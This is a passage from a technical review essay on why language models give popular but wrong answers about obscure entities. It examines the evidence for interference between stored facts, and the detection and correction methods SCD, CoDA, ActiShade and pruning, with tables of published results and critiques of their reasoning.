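When the researchers changed one fact, popular neighbouring facts flipped more often than rare ones. This happened in all four models, even when the changed fact was rare. One possible reason is that some of the original answers were correct guesses. A model that answers "United States" by default will be right about many companies without having stored where they are, and a small change to its weights could replace that default.

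The evidence that changing a popular fact does more damage to other facts is weaker. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B and noisier in the other models. In a separate comparison, with ten changes of each type and no extra training to protect other facts, changes to rare facts did the most damage, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The average flip rate was 85.1% after changes to rare facts, 80.5% after changes to popular ones and 77.1% after changes to facts of average popularity.

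Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the errors came from confusing similar names. They compared the spelling of the entity in the changed fact with that of the entity in each neighbouring fact, for about 139,000 pairs. The last column follows from the other figures:

| Similarity of the names | Share of pairs | Flip rate | Share of all flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 27.5% | 35.1% | 26.8% |
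| 0.2 to 0.4 | 62.5% | 35.6% | 61.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 9.2% | 39.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 or higher | 0.8% | 63.5% | 1.4% |

Similar names explain few of the errors because few pairs have them. But when the names were very similar, the flip rate was nearly twice as high as when they were dissimilar. "Anna Holt" and "Anna Hult" differ in one of nine characters, counting the space, which gives them a similarity of 0.89. Given the table, similar names could still matter a great deal for people like the two bakers.

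Some of the increase may come from differences between the changed facts. Among neighbours at the same distance from the same changed fact, name similarity had almost no correlation with flips. But pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5 made up only about 3% of that comparison, so it is weak evidence about near-identical names. Spelling is also only a rough guide to how similar the keys are inside a model, since two scientists with quite different names can have similar keys.

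### What can an edit show about ordinary recall?

The updating experiments don't test the MLP lookup directly. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They applied it only to the query and value matrices in attention, which help determine where each position attends and what information it collects. The MLP weights didn't change, so the errors can't come from overwriting facts there.

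Changes to popular facts disturbed attention more than changes to rare ones when the model answered questions about immediate neighbours. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average change in attention to the entity was 0.421 for popular facts and 0.187 for rare ones. The difference was in the same direction in two other models. Results were mixed at greater distances, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have found a general cause.

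Training can also create interference that wasn't there before. A matrix can store the birthplaces of Holt and Hult without interference, even though their keys have a similarity of 0.6. Suppose Lisbon scores 10 on the question about Holt, and Oslo scores 1 on the question about Hult. A researcher then trains the memory to answer "Madrid" for Holt, and a simple update along Holt's key raises Madrid's score on her question to 12. The same update gives Madrid a score of 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 on the question about Hult, which is higher than Oslo's 1, so the answer for Hult also changes to Madrid.

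A flip after an edit therefore shows that both answers depend on weights that the training changed, but not that one fact was already interfering with recall of the other. The flip rate also counts any wrong answer about the neighbour, whether it is the new false answer, another popular answer or something unrelated.

The damage can also extend well beyond connected facts. In four tests with 100 changes made at once, Zhang and colleagues asked about facts that shared no entity with the changed ones. Without protection for other facts, the models lost between 9% and 90% of the answers they had previously got right, and more than 75% in three of the tests. Losses this large suggest that fine-tuning had disrupted recall in general. The researchers checked for this problem in the single-change experiments by asking 50 unrelated questions.

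A successful edit also doesn't show where a model normally stores a fact. Geva and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues in which editing weights in one place changed a fact that tracing methods had located elsewhere.

An experiment on ordinary recall would change the model's activations for a single question without changing its weights. Yona and colleagues' method offers a way to do this. If a model wrongly says that Hult was born in Lisbon, researchers could suppress a neuron that gives access to Holt's facts and ask again. If the answer changed to Oslo, that would be evidence that Holt's fact had been interfering, provided that suppressing neurons for other people, including equally famous ones, did not have the same effect.

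## Can overshadowing be detected and corrected, and what do the corrections show?

Deleting a word from a question can reveal that a model is ignoring that word. Subtracting the model's prediction for the shortened question from its prediction for the original often recovers the rare answer. But the detectors make many mistakes, and the corrections fail to fix a large share of the errors. When a correction works on invented facts, the model's weights probably contained some trace of the right answer, though not necessarily the whole fact.

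### Deleting one word at a time

Researchers look for overshadowing by deleting one word from a question, running the model again and comparing the two sets of next-word probabilities. If these are nearly the same, either the model failed to use the deleted word or the word was unnecessary.

In 2025 Zhang and colleagues measured the change with relative pointwise mutual information:

R-PMI(y) = log [p(y|X) / p(y|X′)],

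where X is the full question, X′ is the question without the deleted word, and y is a candidate answer. The value is positive if the word makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. They ignore any candidate with less than 1% of the top candidate's probability, because ratios between tiny probabilities mean little.

Take the question about a famous singer in North Korea, with invented probabilities and each name treated as a single token:

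| Candidate | With "singer" | Without "singer" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong Un | 60% | 70% | ln(60/70) = −0.15 |
| Kim Il Sung | 1.5% | 2% | ln(1.5/2) = −0.29 |
| Hyon Song-wol | 6% | 0.5% | ln(6/2) = 1.10 |

Hyon, the correct answer, needs special treatment because she is a candidate only when the cue is present. Without "singer", her probability falls below the cut-off of 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues say that such an answer escapes the overshadowing. They compare its probability with the lowest probability among the candidates that the cue made less likely, which here is Kim Il Sung's 2%.

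### Which sign means overshadowing?

Zhang and colleagues decide whether the model has overshadowed a word by adding the negative R-PMI values to the scores of the escaping candidates. In the example, the total is −0.15 − 0.29 + 1.10 = 0.66. According to them, a positive total means the model has overshadowed the word, and a negative total means it is using the word properly.

The formula implies the opposite, because escaping candidates raise the total and a candidate can escape only if the word has affected the prediction. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues counted escaping candidates as evidence against overshadowing. The sign probably changed between the two papers while the explanation stayed the same. The 2024 formula, as printed, also has a sign problem, because it gives a positive score to answers that the word makes more likely, although Zhang and colleagues intended those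 to score zero.

Reversing the sign would not fully solve the problem, because the sign alone can't show whether the model neglected a cue or used it properly. If the model ignored "singer" completely, both sets of probabilities would be identical and the total would be zero. If the model worked well and gave Hyon 90%, Kim Jong Un 4% and Kim Il Sung 1%, the total would be about 0.25, which is positive, as it was when the model got the answer wrong.

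Later researchers have interpreted the test in opposite ways. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* picks the word with the most negative sum of R-PMI values, which is a word whose deletion makes other answers much more likely. *ActiShade* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) picks the word that changes the prediction least. Only the second method would select a word that the model ignores completely, and it would do so every time.

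### How accurate are the detectors?

The 2024 study measured detection with F1, which here combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors that trigger an alarm. The scores ranged from 42.1% to 84.3%:

| Questions | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 64.1% | 73.8% |
| Random tokens | 59.4% | 84.3% |
| Time of an event | 42.1% | 62.9% |
| Location of an event | 45.4% | 72.5% |
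| Gender | 42.6% | 68.3% |

A high F1 is easy to get when most answers are wrong. Mistral-7B's hallucination rate on the celebrity questions was 80.6%. If that is the share of wrong answers in the test, flagging every answer would catch every error and be right 80.6% of the time, for an F1 of 89%. The detector scored 64.1%. For the two Llama models, flagging every answer would score 91% and 93%, compared with the detector's 73.8% and 67.5%.

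The detector does better where errors are less common. Pythia-1B's average hallucination rate on event times was 23.6%, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 38%. The detector scored between 42% and 57%, so it provides some information there, but on the celebrity questions it would be more useful to distrust every answer.

In 2025 Zhang and colleagues reported their detector's accuracy instead of F1. It was right 52% to 53% of the time on random tokens, 40% to 43% on event times and 18% to 20% on questions about the history of science. Detection by asking the models whether they were confident in the answer they were about to give was right only 0% to 5% of the time.

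### Subtracting the popular answer

Both founding papers correct the error with contrastive decoding. The 2024 method is self-contrastive decoding (SCD), and the 2025 method is Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge (CoDA). Neither requires more training. After finding a suspicious word, they score each candidate by

log p(y|X) − log p(y|X′),

which is the R-PMI again, and choose the candidate with the highest score. This penalises an answer that the model would give without the cue. In the North Korean example, Kim Jong Un scores −0.15 and Hyon scores 1.10, so the answer changes to Hyon even though the model gives Kim ten times her probability.

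The result can depend on how the method treats escaping candidates. If Kim Il Sung's probability were 7.5% with "singer" and 10% without it, Hyon's CoDA score would be ln(6/10) = −0.51 and Kim Jong Un would still rank first. SCD instead compares an escaping candidate with the highest adjusted score among the others, and is meant to drop those with low confidence.

SCD reduced hallucinations on the celebrity questions more than the alternatives did, but most answers were still wrong:

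| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.6% | 82.7% | 86.1% |
| Repeat the less popular condition | 82.7% | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Add instructions to meet every condition | 80.9% | 81.4% | 83.6% |
| Reason step by step | 78.5% | 79.2% | 87.1% |
| SCD | 65.3% | 69.0% | 76.4% |

The improvements of 11.2% to 39.4% reported in the 2024 abstract are relative reductions. The largest is Phi-2's fall from 23.1% to 14.0% on event times, about nine percentage points. SCD helped less as the data became more imbalanced. On random tokens, it cut Llama-2-7B's rate from 56.3% to 38.5% at a popularity ratio of 10:1, but only from 96.1% to 82.6% at 100:1.

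Repeating the condition did not consistently reduce Llama's errors on event times. The error rate fell at ratios of 10:1 and 100:1 but rose at 25:1 and 50:1. A second mention should help if the model simply overlooked the condition, but it is evidently not enough if the model has only a weak link between the condition and the right answer. The repeated wording also differed from the questions the model had trained on, which may have made the questions harder.

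CoDA produced larger gains. The figures below are exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that agree word for word with the correct one, for Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B:

| Test | Source of the right answer | Llama | Llama with CoDA | Mistral | Mistral with CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-token facts | Training data | 20.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| Time of an event | Training data | 41.4% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 61.2% |
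| Proverbs with a new ending | Prompt | 28.8% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| Altered documents | Prompt | 8.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 27.7% |

Accuracy on random-token facts more than doubled, though both models still got at least half of them wrong. The gains on the last two tests don't show what the weights contain, because the right answer was in the prompt. For the altered documents, taken from the NQ-Swap dataset, researchers replaced the correct answer in a text with another name, and the model was supposed to give the new name.

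Other methods helped less than CoDA or made results worse. On event times, step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.0 point for Llama and 2.5 for Mistral, and choosing the most consistent of several sampled answers lowered it by 1.2 and 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing the most consistent answer reinforces the bias towards popular knowledge, since a model that usually gives the popular answer will also give it in most of the samples. DoLa, which contrasts predictions from different layers of the same model, achieved roughly half of CoDA's gain on event times and random tokens without deleting any words.

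CoDA did little damage to general ability. On five standard benchmarks, the changes in Llama-2-7B's scores ranged from −1.8 to +2.2 points. But the method has to run the model again for each word it tries deleting, and it needs the probabilities of many possible tokens, which companies often don't provide for their models.

### Adding noise instead of deleting words

Deleting a word from a question can remove a cue, but it can also change the question's meaning. This matters most for multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. Ma and colleagues give the example of a question about a famous bridge in the birthplace of the composer of *Gloria in D Major*. If a model overlooks "Gloria", it may search for a *Te Deum* in the same key, retrieve the wrong documents and use them to write an even worse query.

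Ma and colleagues' method, ActiShade, keeps every word but adds random noise to the internal vectors of one phrase at a time. It assumes the overshadowed phrase is the one whose noise changes the model's average output least, and searches for documents that match both that phrase and the question. The model uses the best document to write the next query, and the process repeats until the model has enough information to answer.

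They tested ActiShade on 500 questions from each of three datasets. With Llama-3-8B, it beat the best competing search method on all three. To test the detector separately, they also ran ActiShade without it and with CoDA's deletion method in its place. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one:

| Detection method | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 51.2 | 45.2 |
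| Deletion, as in CoDA | 21.2 | 52.5 | 41.3 |
| Noise | 26.9 | 56.3 | 46.0 |
| Best competing search method | 22.6 | 52.5 | 44.6 |

Deletion made the results worse on two of the three datasets, so a detector that works on short questions may not work on longer ones. Adding too much noise also makes an ignored phrase harder to spot, because the output changes whichever phrase receives the noise.

The phrases ActiShade finds may not be overshadowed. The method always selects a phrase, even if the model has used the whole question correctly, and it can't distinguish a neglected phrase from a redundant one. Ma and colleagues also trained the search component on examples in which the key phrase was the subject of the first step, whether or not a model had overlooked it, so the gains may come partly from starting the search in the right place. The gains also depend on retrieved documents, so they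 don't show that the model had stored the answer.

The models in this comparison date from 2024. SCD and CoDA appear to have no published tests on the leading models of 2026, which reason at length before answering and often search the web. A word that an older model ignored in a single prediction might come up again during that reasoning, though the founding papers' results with step-by-step prompts are not encouraging.

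### Pruning the network

*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* corrects the error by removing parts of the model. The researchers first use a simplified R-PMI to find the cue and the two competing answers. They then build a knowledge circuit, as they did to analyze attention to the cue, and search for the number of connections that gives the rare answer the largest lead over the popular one. The model answers using only these connections.

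They report four examples from Pythia-410M, which they had fine-tuned on invented facts. The full model preferred the dominant answer in each case, and the pruned model preferred the rare one. The probability of the rare answer's first token changed as follows:

| Invented subject of the question | Full model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Chrono-Filter | 20.4% | 32.2% |
| Psionic wave emitter | 17.7% | 46.3% |
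| Ectoplasmic Conduit | 2.4% | 47.2% |
| Shard Relic | 6.7% | 51.0% |

(The paper's predictions for the Chrono-Filter appear in the wrong columns. The scores it gives for the two models match only if the columns are exchanged, as they are here.)

These examples show that pruning can work, but not how often. The researchers chose the questions during the recovery phase of training, when the model had already begun to learn the exceptions, and they report no overall success rate. Each answer is also only a first token, such as "E" for the psionic wave emitter, which could begin many different answers.

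Since the search adjusts the circuit separately for each question to favour the rare answer, it might also find one that favours almost any other plausible candidate. The researchers could check by searching for a circuit that promotes another of the model's top candidates. If this worked as often, a successful repair would reveal little about what the model had stored.

### Why not rebalance the training data?

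The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes mitigation, which corrects a model after pretraining, from prevention, which improves the data or the training. SCD, CoDA, ActiShade and pruning are all mitigation. If imbalance causes the error, a natural way to prevent it would be to repeat rare facts or give them more weight during training.

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues rejected the standard methods for imbalanced data as unsuitable for text generation. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so its developers can count the examples in each and give the rare ones more weight. To do the same for a language model, developers would have to list every condition that might overshadow another, which isn't feasible for web text.

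That objection doesn't apply to a small fine-tuning dataset, where developers know which statements are rare. The founding papers did not test rebalancing, though their own data would have allowed it, and there appear to be no published experiments that use it specifically to reduce overshadowing. Rebalancing might also cause errors. Extra weight on a rare statement would increase the influence of any mistake in it, and too much could make the model give the rare answer where the dominant one is correct.

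### Does a corrected answer have to be a stored one?

CoDA can recover a rare answer only if the model already gives it at least 1% of the top candidate's probability and the cue benefits it more than the other candidates. A successful correction therefore shows that the rare answer already had some support in the model.

The experiments with random tokens provide the best evidence that this support came from training. The tokens have no meaningful connection to one another, and a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so lucky guesses could not plausibly have raised Mistral's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. The weights must therefore have held some trace of many rare statements even when the model gave another answer.

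However, that trace could be less than the full fact. Suppose a model has learned that a certain context usually leads to one answer and occasionally to another, but not which cue goes with which answer. Without the cue, it assigns the dominant answer a probability of 90% and the rare one 8%. An unfamiliar cue makes it less certain, changing the probabilities to 80% and 14%. The scores are then ln(80/90) = −0.12 and ln(14/8) = 0.56, so CoDA chooses the rare answer, which is correct even though the model never stored the link between the cue and that answer.

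With ordinary language, subtraction could promote a correct answer that the model never learned from any statement about the subject. Asked for an African researcher, a model might give more probability to names that are common in Africa, and one of them might happen to be right. Questions about gender have few possible answers, so demoting the popular one may be enough to leave the correct one on top.

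A suitable control would train two models on the same data, except that only the first model's data would pair each rare cue with its answer. The cues and answers would appear equally often in other statements in both datasets. If CoDA recovered the right answer to 28% of the rare questions in the first model and 3% in the second, most of the recoveries would depend on training on the pairs. A second test would question the first model about cues that were not in its training data. If CoDA produced the rare answer for those cues too, the model would have learned only that the answer sometimes follows the context.

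The closest experiment concerns ordinary trivia rather than overshadowing. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) put each question six times to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They treated a fact as known if all six answers were correct and unknown if none were. They looked for known facts that a model got wrong under a different prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate.

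The researchers tried to correct both kinds of error by steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones.

Simhi and colleagues argue that steering can succeed only when the model has the relevant knowledge. The difference between the two groups supports them, but a single successful correction doesn't prove that the model knew the fact, because steering also produced correct answers for 5% to 7% of the unknown facts. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, and others may have come from knowledge that six attempts failed to bring out. The studies of SCD, CoDA and pruning lack a baseline rate for unknown facts.

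A failed correction is even weaker evidence that a fact is missing, because steering failed to correct at least 79% of the errors on known facts. Models can also contradict their own knowledge in ordinary use. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues found in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* that models often compare two entities incorrectly, for example when asked which of two rivers is longer, even when they know the numbers they need.

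Even a full trace of the rare fact wouldn't show that the popular fact had interfered with it, since subtraction can also help a fact that the model learned only weakly. If the model has no trace of the fact, SCD and CoDA still choose the highest-scoring candidate, which may replace a popular wrong answer with an obscure wrong one. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by combining contrastive decoding with the option not to answer.

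## Does a blended answer prove that stored facts interfere?

A blended answer doesn't prove that stored facts interfere. Interference would produce one, but a model can also give a blended answer because it never learned the rare fact, the name is ambiguous, it applied a general rule or it neglected the distinguishing cue. Recent experiments show that learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of similar entities, which is good evidence that interference happens in real language models. They don't show that interference causes a trained model to confuse an obscure person with a famous one.

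### From the answer to the cause

Suppose a model says that the obscure baker Anna Hult comes from Lisbon. This is true of the better-known Anna Holt, while Hult comes from Oslo. The argument for crosstalk has four premises:

1. The answer is false of Hult and true of Holt.
2. The model took the answer from what it had stored about Holt.
3. The model had also stored the correct answer about Hult.
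4. During recall, Holt's fact contributed more to the output than Hult's did.

The answer establishes only the first premise. Even that means less than it seems, because almost any wrong answer of the right type is true of somebody. For example, every large city is the birthplace of many people. "Lisbon" is evidence of a connection to Holt only if the model gives it more often for Hult than for bakers with quite different names.

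Hoover and colleagues assume the third premise when they compare hallucinations to the false memories in their network. They imagine a model with a known set of stored facts, where a false memory can appear while the true ones remain intact. Nobody has a complete list of the facts a language model has stored, so researchers have to show separately that it stored the rare fact.

### When the popular answer is the best guess

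If a name is ambiguous, the popular answer can be the right one to give. Suppose that 95% of mentions of the surname Holt concern Anna Holt of Lisbon, and 5% concern Peter Holt, a baker from Cork. A user asks where the Holt who won a regional prize was born, and the words "regional prize" are four times as likely in text about Peter as in text about Anna. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the cue by the relative likelihood of the cue:

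odds of Anna to Peter = (95/5) × (1/4) = 19/4.

The probability that the question is about Anna is therefore 19/23, or about 83%. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often it is right, should answer "Lisbon". That answer would be right on about 83 of 100 such questions, compared with about 17 for "Cork".

The calibrated model gets every question about Peter wrong, even though it may have stored both birthplaces perfectly and weighted the cue correctly. Under the 2025 definition, these errors count as overshadowing. To change the answer, a single cue would have to be more than 19 times as likely for Peter as for the other person. Three independent cues of the original strength would also change it, because they would make the odds 19 to 64 in Peter's favor.

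A full name usually makes clear who is meant, but a misspelling can make it ambiguous. Suppose writers mention Holt 1,000 times as often as Hult, and misspell Holt's name as "Hult" in one of every 200 mentions. There are then five misspelled mentions of Holt for every real mention of Hult, so a model that treats "Hult" as a typing error is probably right.

Ambiguity can't explain the errors in the controlled training experiments, where the cue in each rare statement identifies the correct answer. It also doesn't fully explain the errors on names such as Boeing and Amazon. When Sedova and colleagues told models which type of entity a name referred to, about three fifths of the errors on the less familiar meanings remained.

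### Guessing when the fact is missing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* opens with a question about the birthday of its first author, Adam Kalai. In three attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. The changing answers suggest that the model was guessing rather than recalling one strong competing fact, even though each date is the birthday of millions of people.

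The paper's proof compares giving an answer with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Roughly,

rate of wrong answers ≥ 2 × rate of wrong judgements,

minus two corrections, which are small when the model is well calibrated and there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones misjudges about half of them, so nearly all the birthdays it gives will be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

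The proof doesn't depend on the network's design, so it doesn't require crosstalk. Later training can preserve this guessing, because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. A model that has to guess a baker's birthplace may well choose a city it associates with bakers, which could be Holt's.

*PhantomBench* measures how often models answer when there is no fact to recall. The researchers made 62,411 names and terms by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never occur in the Dolma text collection. When asked directly whether an invented concept existed, six widely used models said yes 16.2% of the time. When asked what it meant, they gave an explanation 33.4% of the time. How often models declined to answer about invented concepts correlated more strongly with how often they declined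 for rare real concepts (0.755) than for common ones (0.322).

A confident answer about an obscure entity is therefore poor evidence that the model stored anything about it. But the results don't rule out crosstalk, because the invented names share words with real ones. A question about the Battle for Wagner could retrieve fragments of facts about Wagner or about real battles, and these could supply the details of the answer even though there is no correct fact to override.

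### Errors from limited memory

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* explains why a model might accept false claims even if it has learned every fact. The paper treats the model as a device that gives each plausible claim a score for how likely it is to be true. The facts follow no pattern, and they make up a tiny share of all plausible claims. The central theorem gives the least memory that any such device needs:

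bits per fact = KL(scores of facts ‖ scores of false claims).

KL divergence measures how different two distributions are, so a device needs more memory to separate facts from false claims more clearly. The researchers then work out the best use of a limited memory when the penalty is log loss, the usual measure in training. The device should give every fact the same high score. Most false claims should score zero, but a fraction q of them should get the same high score as the facts, where

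q = 2^(−bits per fact).

With 5 bits per fact, the device accepts 1 in 32 false claims. If there are 99 plausible but wrong birthplaces for Hult, it accepts about three of them, and no cut-off on the score can separate those three from Oslo. With 10 bits per fact, it accepts about 1 in 1,000.

The researchers tested this on small transformers trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. As the theorem predicts, some false strings scored as high as the true ones. They got similar results when they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters on invented ID numbers and on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

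However, the theorem doesn't explain why one of the accepted birthplaces should be Lisbon. Since the facts are random, neither Holt's similarity to Hult nor her popularity matters. The theorem also covers storage methods quite unlike a neural network, such as Bloom filters. These compact data structures accept a false item when other items happen to have set all the bits used to check it. That is a kind of interference, but between arbitrary items. Limited memory can therefore explain why a model accepts some false claims about Hult, but not why those claims tend to be true of someone similar and better known.

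### Did the model store the rare fact?

Strong models have stored many of the facts they fail to recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if most of the model's answers were right on either task. They counted it as known only if the model also passed four ordinary questions without this context. Two of those questions reversed the fact, such as by asking which band first played at a certain club.

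The GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. They had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of the two often differed by more than 25 percentage points. Reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall without it.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as storing a fact but must answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 90% chance on each, it would appear to store 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴). Results on the same fact are surely related, so the real effect is smaller. The difference between popular and obscure facts is also harder to explain this way. Calderon and colleagues'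 results therefore make it less likely that the strongest models get obscure Wikipedia facts wrong mainly because they never learned them. But their categories depend only on whether answers were right, so they don't show whether a wrong answer belonged to a better-known entity.

Rewording the question is another way to look for stored facts. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, from October 2026, divides confident errors into two types. If some rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the correct answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does, it is a "confabulation". The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions and sorted their wrong answers with ten rewordings of each question:

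| Instructions to the model | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Model expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| "I don't know" allowed | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The persistent errors look mostly like guesses, since nearly all of them disappeared when the models were allowed to express uncertainty. In the other errors, almost two thirds of the total, the models may have stored the correct fact but failed to retrieve it with the original wording. Rewording the question changes the key, which could reduce crosstalk, but it could also make the distinguishing cue easier to detect.

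Some of the semantic illusions may be lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random among 20 answers each time has a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. The researchers checked that the rewordings didn't give hints, but this doesn't rule out luck. A confabulation may also be a semantic illusion if someone finds a better wording. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper limit on how much knowledge can't be retrieved with these prompts.

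### A general rule or a neglected cue

A model can also give the popular answer without confusing two people. If it has learned that bakers named Anna usually come from Lisbon, it may apply this rule to Hult. Most overshadowing datasets encourage models to learn such a rule.

Neglect of the cue is harder to separate from crosstalk. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues published tests with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone who could be either of the two, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately. These are the error rates with little or no reasoning:

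| Model | Names only | Names only, both facts known | Names only, at least one fact not known | Full profiles in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.1% | 0% |

DeepSeek did only slightly better when it knew both facts, so missing knowledge can't be its main problem. All four models could use the decisive fact when the scientists' profiles were in the prompt, but they had more trouble when they had to recall the profiles. Stored facts about similar scientists may have interfered, or the models may have given the decisive fact too little weight when they had no text to compare it with. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate to 6.2% and DeepSeek's to 10.6%, but hardly helped GPT.

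Hu and colleagues' theory doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, because it assumes, rather than demonstrates, that the model neglects the cue. They assume that the wording of the question doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, and conclude that the more frequent association wins. In the example of the two people called Holt, this means leaving the odds at 19 to 1 instead of lowering them to 19 to 4. The researchers describe their evidence as behavioural, and did not measure how often the associations occur in the training data.

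### Evidence that similarity matters

The published experiment closest to a direct test of crosstalk separately varies the number of new facts and their similarity to old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught models which countries invented places are in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers then asked the models about real places whose countries the models had known before this training.

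The models learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million city-like names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points. With random identifiers, it fell by no more than 4 points, however many facts the researchers added. This difference is hard to explain if the models had run out of capacity or learned to guess more often.

The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two parts of a city-like name with pieces of identifiers. They measured how similar each type was to real cities inside the model before training, then taught the model 10,000 facts of each type:

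| New names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the results with the same kind of associative memory that produces crosstalk. Each new fact adds a little to the scores of answers about other places, in proportion to the similarity of their keys. The chance of forgetting an old fact decreases as this ratio increases:

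m / (η√(S/d)), with S = M × average squared similarity.

Here m is the old answer's lead over the next-best answer, η is the size of the training steps, d is the number of dimensions, and M is the number of new facts. With everything else equal, the ratio would double if d were four times as large or if M were a quarter as large.

The formula predicts the order of the losses in the table, but it doesn't work with the raw similarities when M also changes. For a million random identifiers, S is roughly 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 202,500. For 10,000 city-like names, it is 10,000 × 0.71², or about 5,000. The identifiers should therefore cause much larger losses, but they caused smaller ones, probably because all the vectors share a large component that makes even unrelated names look similar. Kaplan and colleagues say their account predicts the order of the effects but not their exact size.

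A general rule could also explain some of the damage. A model trained on thousands of examples like "Bergadena is in Greece" may learn that the parts of a place name are weak evidence of its country, which would hurt its answers about real cities. It could apply a separate rule to names that contain pieces of identifiers, so the damage would again decrease as the names became less city-like.

A related experiment points to the MLP layers. Kaplan and colleagues trained a Qwen model on ordinary facts it didn't know, updating only some of its weights. When they trained only the MLP layers, the model learned 94% of the new facts, and its accuracy on other facts it already knew was 78%, the same as when they trained all the weights. When they trained only attention, the model learned just 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on the facts it already knew was 93%.

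All these results concern damage from new training, not recall in a model that learned both facts together. The researchers also didn't make some of the new facts more frequent than others, and their measure of forgetting counts any wrong answer, whether or not it came from a similar place.

### Is the right answer still inside the model?

If crosstalk causes the error, the correct answer should still have some support when the model gives the wrong one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) tested for this support in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 questions from PopQA and examining only the first token of each answer. The correct answer was counted as readable if it scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight other answers to the same type of question.

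Three methods of reading the model's layers found the correct answer in 23% to 43% of the errors. A control method trained on random labels flagged 10% to 15%. The three methods often disagreed about which errors contained the correct answer, and all three found it in only 10% to 16% of errors. So the correct answer is present in some form in a sizeable minority of errors, as crosstalk predicts, but most errors show no clear trace of it.

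Ruscio and Thompson then changed the final scores. When they raised the correct answer's support to the level typical of the model's successes, it became the top choice in 83% to 92% of the errors. When they instead set the strongest rival's support to its typical level in successes, the correct answer became the top choice in only 3% to 8%. At first sight, this suggests that the model erred because the correct answer had too little support rather than because a popular one had too much.

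Neither figure establishes whether stored facts interfere. The researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction of the first change, so it can succeed even if the model never stored the fact. Readable answers were somewhat harder to restore than unreadable ones. The second change weakens a rival answer without removing it, and another wrong answer can take its place. It also comes at the end of the computation, when interference during the lookup may already have changed several scores.

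Word frequency explains few of the errors. The model's average preferences favoured the wrong answer it gave in 67% to 82% of cases, and these preferences were related to word frequency. But removing the direction associated with word frequency corrected only 2% to 5% of the errors.

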